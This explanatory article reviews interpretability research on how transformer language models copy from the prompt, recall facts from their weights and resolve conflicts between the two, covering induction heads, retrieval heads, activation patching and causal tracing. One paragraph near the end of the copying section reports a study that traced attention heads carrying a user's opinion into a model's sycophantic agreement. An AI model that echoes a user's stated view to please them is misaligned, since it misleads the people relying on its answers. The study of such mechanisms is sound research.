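# How language models copy, recall and suppress knowledge, and why research has concentrated on recall

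## How a transformer builds an answer and how researchers trace it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It can answer by repeating something from the text it has just read or by retrieving something it learned in training. Some of its internal parts also lower the odds of a word that other parts make more likely. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output by the computation inside it, have described all three processes. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Competition of Mechanisms* that most of this work looks at one mechanism at a time.

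The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" sets copying against recall. It is one of 62,992 prompts that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, generated by filling one template with mismatched countries and capitals. A model may answer Warsaw, the memory answer, or London, the context answer. The memory answer comes from the model's parametric knowledge ("memory" for short), which it learned in training and holds in its weights. The context answer comes from the context, the text that the model reads before answering. A prompt that contradicts memory creates a knowledge conflict. Which answer is preferable depends on the situation. Yu and colleagues note that a user may want the prompt to override an outdated fact in memory, or may want the model to ignore a false statement in the prompt.

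### The residual stream

Software called a tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A city's name may span several tokens, so experimenters often look only at the first token of an answer, or keep only answers that are one token long.

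The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 and 32 respectively). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it:

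$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ is the MLP output. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the final vector after $L$ layers is a plain sum of the starting vector and everything the layers wrote:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes to it stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it by writing the opposite. They saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads cancel information in this way.

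The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, which in the Poland prompt is the colon after "A". That stream initially contains no information about Poland or London, so the information behind any answer has to come from elsewhere.

### What MLP layers and attention heads do

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix: $m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$. Each number in $\sigma(W_{in}x)$ is the activation of one neuron. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as having two weight vectors. One determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the other is what the neuron adds to the stream when active. Many recent models add a gate between the two matrices, but the layer still reads from and writes to the same position. An MLP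 could therefore turn the vector at "Poland" into one that points towards Warsaw, but it could not move the result to the colon.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separable parts. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines where the head looks. For a current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ it yields a score,

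$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes once it has looked:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

At the colon, one head might put most of its attention weight on "London" and write a vector that favours London. Another might attend mostly to "Poland" and write a vector that favours Warsaw. A head can also attend to "London" and write a vector that counts against London. A map of attention weights shows only where a head attends, which is the QK half of its computation, so it would look the same for a head that copies a word and a head that suppresses it.

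### From the final vector to the odds of an answer

To turn the last vector into a prediction, the model rescales it (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit $z_t$. Softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

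Dividing the probability of Warsaw by that of London makes the denominator disappear:

$$\frac{p_{\text{Warsaw}}}{p_{\text{London}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{Warsaw}} - z_{\text{London}}}$$

So the difference between two logits determines the odds between two answers. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 2.7 to 1 for Warsaw, and 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the odds unchanged, so the logit difference is a convenient measure of what makes the model favor one answer over the other. But it compares only these two tokens, and only at the next position. The model may well begin its reply with "The", so Yu and colleagues counted answers by letting it write a full sentence and checking which city appeared.

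### Reading the stream without changing it

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the stream after a middle layer, skipping the later layers. It normalises the stream, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and reads off the tokens with the highest logits. On GPT-2, these guesses approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. At the colon of the Poland prompt, the lens would give a logit for Warsaw and one for London after every layer.

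The lens assumes that middle layers encode tokens in the same way as the last layer, and that assumption can fail. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens worked poorly on several other model families. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. Even where the readings look sensible, they can be skewed towards some tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average lens prediction and the average final prediction, compared as probability distributions, differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. So if the lens shows London ahead at layer 15 and Warsaw at layer 20, the model may have shifted from one to the other, or the lens may be biased towards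 London at layer 15.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which corrects for much of this. It learns a small translation for each layer, fitted so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible, and was far less biased. Both lenses show only which answer one can decode from the stream at a given point, so Zhang and colleagues class this family of methods as correlational.

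Logit attribution asks who put the answer there. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term for each component $c$ (the starting vector, each head, each MLP layer):

$$z_{\text{Warsaw}} - z_{\text{London}} = \sum_c (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot \tilde{c}$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the component's output after rescaling. The split is exact only if one holds the rescaling factor at the value it had in the actual run, since the factor itself depends on the whole sum. Yu and colleagues computed this term for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b in order to find heads that push towards one city or the other.

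Attribution measures a component's direct contribution, the part of its output that reaches the logits without passing through any other component. A head might score close to zero and still be indispensable if it moves information from "Poland" to the question mark, where a later head uses it.

### Ablation, and why it disagrees with attribution

Ablation tests a component by replacing its output and letting the rest of the model run. If the Warsaw–London difference falls, the component was helping the model favor Warsaw over London. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a model, and later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a toolkit for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, lists zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. Using the component's average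 output over a dataset is somewhat safer, and so is resampling, which uses its output from another prompt.

Ablation is also imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model's activations on a factual prompt also encode that the text is English and that it concerns a location. Removing a component can lower Warsaw's logit by disturbing either of these, so the drop does not show that the component holds the fact.

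Ablating a component can have a larger or smaller effect than attribution predicts, because it removes the component's direct contribution and can also change what later components do. Suppose a head adds 2 to the Warsaw–London difference. If nothing downstream changes, removing the head lowers the difference by 2. If a later MLP layer had been using the head's output to add 1 more, the difference falls by 3. But if a later head reacts to the removal by adding 1.5 of its own, the difference falls by only 0.5. The total causal effect is the direct contribution plus the downstream effects, which can be positive or negative.

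When a component is removed, later components often offset the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both the direct contribution and the effect of removal (ablation) in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger, partly because of self-repair. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component contributed nothing. To isolate the direct effect, researchers can change a component while holding those between it and the output at their original values, as Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) explain in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*.

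### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more selective intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

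If the third run favours Paris where the second favoured Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Writing $LD$ for the logit difference between Paris and Rome, the usual score is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the clean result completely.

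Patching finds only components that process the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which mechanism the experiment can trace. With the Poland prompt as the clean one, changing "London" to "Paris" traces how the context answer travels through the model, but not how the model recalls Warsaw, since both prompts ask about Poland. Changing both mentions of "Poland" to "France" traces recall instead, because the memory answer changes while the context answer stays the same. Studying the conflict itself is harder. The obvious contrast, replacing "London" with "Warsaw", removes the contradiction but also changes which city the model could copy, and a patching score cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

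The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an answer needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does not break it. An experimenter who tries only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit, the set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour.

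Technical choices that look minor can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL. One swaps the subject for a similar one. The other adds random noise to the subject's vectors, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to trace where a model recalls facts. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, which can hide components that suppress an answer. If London's probability is already near zero in the corrupted run, a component that lowers it further barely changes that probability.

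These cautions still apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts a circuit as well supported only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout cuts a connection and leaves the components at both ends in place. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They applied this to a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the Poland prompt, one could block the colon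 from attending to "London" at different depths and see where this affects the answer.

The method tests where information travels, while patching a hidden state shows its location. It has two limitations. Blocking the direct route has little effect if information about London reaches the colon through a token in between. And because attention weights must sum to one, removing one raises the others, so the head reads more from the other tokens. Ortu and colleagues avoid this second problem by rescaling a single weight after the softmax, which leaves the rest unchanged.

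### Facts as triples, and the CounterFact dataset

To run such experiments on thousands of facts, researchers need a uniform format, usually a triple of subject, relation and object, written $(s, r, o)$. The fact about Poland becomes (Poland, has capital, Warsaw). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

The most common source of such triples in this literature is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each of its 21,919 records pairs the true object of a triple with a false one drawn from other triples with the same relation, so that a city replaces a city. A record also contains two paraphrases of the prompt, which test whether an edit survives rewording, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects with the same true object, which test whether the edit has changed other facts. For the Eiffel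 Tower and Paris, a neighbour might be the Louvre. Notation differs between papers. Meng and colleagues write $o^*$ for the false object and $o^c$ for the true one, while McGrath and colleagues use the same symbols the other way round.

Geva and colleagues gave the model only the subject and relation, which tests recall without any conflict. Ortu and colleagues created a contradiction by putting the false object into the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". This is a substitution conflict, which comes from a single false sentence, whereas in a coherent conflict a fluent passage supports the false claim. Both teams kept only facts that the model already completed correctly, and Ortu and colleagues also required every object to be a single token. These filters guarantee that the model has a memorized answer to trace, but they also limit the findings to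 facts it has learned well.

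## Copying text from the prompt

Ordinary text is so repetitive that a model can predict much of it by copying. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, occur earlier in the same 4,000-token window.

Even very small models copy. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, and judged that 10 of its 12 heads were copying. When such a head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit. What these heads copy depends on statistics learned in training. One might copy "Google" after "by" because company names often follow "by", but it cannot use the fact that "Google" has already followed "by" earlier in the prompt. A model needs a second layer to do that, and Elhage and colleagues called the heads that do it induction heads.

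### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head. Take the prompt of Ortu and colleagues without its opening word: "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". If each word is one token, the steps are:

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and writes its identity into the residual stream. The stream at "Google" now contains the information that "by" came before it.
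2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "by", with what the previous-token head wrote at each earlier position. The match is at "Google", so the head attends to "Google".
3. The head's OV matrix turns the vector at "Google" into one that raises the logit of "Google".

The trick is in the second step. Normally a head's score for an earlier position $j$ depends on the token at $j$. Here the stream at $j$ also contains the previous-token head's output, so the score for the current position $i$ includes the term

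$$\frac{e_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $e_i$ is the starting vector of the current token and $e_{j-1}$ that of the token before position $j$. In an induction head, this term is large when the two tokens are the same. The token at $j$, which the head will copy, does not appear in it.

The head repeats these steps throughout the second sentence. At the second "was", for example, it raises the logit of "developed". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. Some induction heads match more than one preceding token.

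GPT-2 may also have a second way to do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that an earlier head finds the previous "by" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This method works only in models that add information about position to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues checked that these heads do not depend on familiar phrases by giving their two-layer model a random sequence of tokens three times over. The heads still attended to the right tokens, even though statistics from training are useless on such a text.

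### Evidence from training and ablation

Olsson and colleagues used this test to define induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They then asked how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

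They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap widened abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log probability), after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period, but one-layer models showed neither change. They then changed the architecture so that each key could include the key of the token before it, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

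Ablation gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and their training data for large models covered only about 15 points in time. They also thought it plausible that the models had learned to combine layers in general, which would have produced induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time and confounded the result. They therefore called their evidence for large models correlational.

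Later experiments suggest that induction heads contribute causally to copying, but don't settle how much. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on a controlled task and again found a sudden drop in error as the induction circuit formed. Cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the second layer was producing the answers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it tested. Ablating the strongest head reduced copying, but ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the drops were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP.

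Larger models are also harder to analyze. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, reports compensation in Pythia-160M, where some heads grew stronger as others weakened. In the smaller Pythia-14M, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats the pair of heads as a sufficient explanation only for the two-layer model and says the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

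### Choosing which name to copy

Some prompts contain two words that a model could plausibly copy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

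At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads also provide this information here, rather than supplying the answer. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information and alter the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to John. They attend mostly to Mary and copy her name. The circuit also contains negative heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

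To test whether the name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's OV matrix as if the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The name was in the top five in more than 95% of cases for the three name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover head will therefore copy almost any name it attends to. Whether it copies Mary or John depends on which name it attends to, and other heads influence that.

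The circuit explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. With everything else ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Knocking out all three name mover heads lowered the difference by only 5%, because backup name mover heads compensated, an example of self-repair. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The team did not work out what the MLPs contribute, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed.

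Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail more often. They inserted "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave John a higher probability than Mary in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The 0.7% error rate on ordinary prompts is low partly because it compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured how often GPT-2 Small produced the expected name and got 79.7%, presumably because some other token was often more probable than either name.

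Training can strengthen or destroy this kind of copying. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small further on such sentences. The existing name mover heads became stronger, and some backup heads became name mover heads. Training on sentences that ended in a name absent from the prompt, such as Stephanie, made the name mover heads lose their ability to copy the indirect object. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

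### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The names in Wang and colleagues' prompts were single tokens, but many words span several. A tokenizer may split "waxwing", for example, into "w", "ax" and "wing". A model could copy such a word one token at a time or as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that different attention heads do these two kinds of copying in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

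Feucht and colleagues used prompts made of random tokens, a word such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. Just before the word was due to recur, they patched the output of one head at a time from this prompt into a prompt without the earlier copy. They measured whether the patch raised the probability of "ax", the token after next. If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since it acted before the model had reached "w". They call such a head a concept induction head. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. The two rankings of heads overlapped little. Token heads tended to attend to the next token ("w"), and concept heads to the end of the word ("wing").

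Ablation gave further evidence that the two routes are separate. With its top token heads removed, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Removing the top concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, but left verbatim copying intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

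The information that concept heads carry does not seem tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the meaning. Feucht and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who argue that function vector heads matter more than token induction heads when a model learns a task from a few examples. This weakens the broad hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, though Olsson's group measured in-context learning differently.

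The two kinds of head overlap. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed their tests on random tokens and also attended to the matching word in another language. Feucht and colleagues found heads that attended both to the next token and to the end of the word, and the two routes were harder to separate for single-token words. Experiments that allow only single-token answers, like that of Ortu and colleagues, therefore make it hard to tell which route a model used.

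A prompt can also influence an answer without containing the answer's tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's opinion about which answer is right. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads met both criteria for an induction head, and none of the ten main opinion heads was among them. The same opinion heads were also involved when the user described an answer without using any of its tokens.

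### Retrieving a passage from a long prompt

Induction heads rely on a repeated token, but a question about a long document may share few words with the passage that answers it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy in this situation. They hid a sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head counted as copying a token if the model was writing that token and the head attended most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence that it copied:

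$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

Masking heads gives better evidence than the score, which reflects only where a head attends. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, all the models tested scored below 50 on finding the hidden sentence, whereas masking random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently but made things up, for example recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

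Wu and colleagues chose hidden facts that the models could not already know. This rules out recall as an explanation, but it also means the models had no remembered answer that could compete with the copied one. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered general questions directly, presumably from memory. Masking them did impair step-by-step reasoning, which requires the model to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

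Later work has refined the definition. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads, which are triggered by local repetition, from retrieval heads, which are triggered by the content a question requires. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that the original score counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads that retrieve a passage for the model to paraphrase. Wu and colleagues also reported that retrieval heads form during the original training and persist when developers train a model further, and this finding has held up in newer models. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found many retrieval heads already present in 0.6-billion-parameter models before further training. In one of these models, further training raised the average number from four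 to seven, and all the original heads remained.

### Matching without checking

The basic induction mechanism does not check whether the text it copies is true. In the iPhone prompt, the head attends to "Google" because "by" came before it. Olsson and colleagues point out that this match depends little on what the attended token is. If the first sentence had named Apple, the head would have attended to "Apple" for the same reason and raised that word's logit instead. Neither matching nor copying requires the head to compare the word with what the model learned about the iPhone. Ortu and colleagues attribute the copying of false statements in their prompts to heads of this kind.

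Copying can lead to wrong predictions even when nothing in the text is false. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Godey and Artzi made the decision to copy an explicit part of the model. Their design adds a component that points to earlier positions in the text, and mixes its prediction with the usual one:

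$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction for token $v$, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the share of the pointer's attention on earlier occurrences of $v$, and $\lambda$ determines how much the model copies. Models with this component relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the component did part of what those heads would otherwise do. The models learned $\lambda$ only by predicting the next token, so training rewarded copying whenever the text repeated itself, whether or not the repeated statement was true.

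Other parts of the model can still control a copying head. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads shift the name mover heads' attention away from John without changing how they copy. A component that detected a false statement could in principle act on copying heads in the same way, but it would need access to what the model had learned about the statement's subject.

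## Recalling a fact from the weights

An induction head can copy "London" without using any information about Poland. To answer "Warsaw", a model has to use "capital" and "Poland" to produce a word that isn't in the prompt. Researchers have tried to find the layers and token positions where this happens.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer as

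$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function. This is the same MLP as before, with new names for each neuron's two weight vectors. The one that determines which inputs activate the neuron is its key, $k_i$ (a row of $K$), and the one that the neuron adds to the stream is its value, $v_i$ (a row of $V$).

Any MLP layer fits this formula, so the open question was what the keys and values contain. The team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

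Values were harder to interpret than keys. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the word that followed its key's strongest example. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it, so the output was a blend of values rather than one retrieved entry.

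The experiment dealt with patterns in text and did not test whether a neuron holds a fact such as Poland's capital. Later work on knowledge neurons made that stronger claim. The key-value interpretation is still used, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes a true statement. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", noise on the starting vectors of "The Space Needle" made "Seattle" less likely. The team then restored one activation $h$ at a time from the clean run. The effect of that activation is the probability it recovers for the answer $o$:

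$$IE = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the prompt's last position also had large effects, as expected. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

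To test the role of the MLPs further, the team restored the vector at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring a higher one still did. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead produced no such contrast. The middle MLPs therefore seem to turn an encoding of the name into something that later layers can use.

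Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP reads an encoding of the subject and adds remembered properties, and that attention in high layers copies the accumulated result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of these middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Tracing supports the first proposal better than the second. It shows which activations carry enough information to restore the answer, but the weights that produce those activations could lie in several layers, and researchers dispute whether tracing identifies which weights to edit. The noise used to corrupt the input probably also inflated the effects measured for MLPs, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison of corruption methods suggests.

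### Three steps from subject to answer

In the 2023 study that introduced attention knockout, Geva and colleagues traced information from the subject to the answer. They ran GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation came first whichever order the prompt used. From this and further tests, the team derived three steps:

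1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the first step cannot single out ownership from the subject's other attributes. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model processes "Music" without access to "owned by".

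To measure enrichment, the team applied the logit lens to the subject's vector and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to almost half. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

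For the third step, they checked whether the top token of an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute. Some heads seem to store part of the fact in their own weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer.

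This gives attention a larger role than the copying Meng and colleagues proposed. But the evidence relies on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers. Also, in almost a third of prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token.

### Turning "France" into "Paris" at the last position

Lv and colleagues found a different division of labour. They studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", mainly in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The logit lens, applied at the last position, shows "France" becoming prominent in layer 9 (counting from 0) and "Paris" overtaking it in layer 10, before the last layer weakens both. Lv and colleagues credit Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick with describing this sequence earlier. The sequence resembles a function call in which the model first obtains the argument, France, and then applies a function, get_capital.

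Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, pass the argument, which is the country's name. Both attend mainly to the name, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points towards it (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). The MLP in layer 10 then applies the function. Its output was nearly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of both "France" and "Paris", so the logit lens showed almost nothing about how it does this.

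Lv and colleagues used linear regression to split the MLP's output $m$ into rescaled copies of what was already there and a remainder $b$:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the residual stream at the start of the layer, and the $w$ terms are fitted numbers. They then projected $b$ onto the plane that contains the vectors for "France" and "Paris". There, $b$ pointed close to the direction from "France" to "Paris", with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding $b$ to the stream therefore makes "Paris" more likely relative to "France". The similarity was only 0.361 for the whole MLP output, so the high value for $b$ depends on the regression having separated the parts correctly.

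In both accounts, late attention carries information about the subject to the last position, but they differ on what that information is. For Geva and colleagues it is usually the attribute itself, while for Lv and colleagues it is mostly the subject's name, which an MLP still has to convert. Each team's evidence is also partly consistent with the other account. Geva and colleagues found that the answer ranked first in some MLP outputs, and Lv and colleagues found that the head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small can already map some countries to their capitals from the country's starting vector alone. The balance between attribute and name may also depend on the facts tested, since Lv and colleagues used two relations (capitals and product developers) and CounterFact covers many more.

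### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, questioned whether any one component selects the right attribute. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". One component could raise the scores of everything associated with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, and another could raise the scores of all countries, such as Spain and Italy. Together they would favour Italy, the correct answer, although neither singles it out alone.

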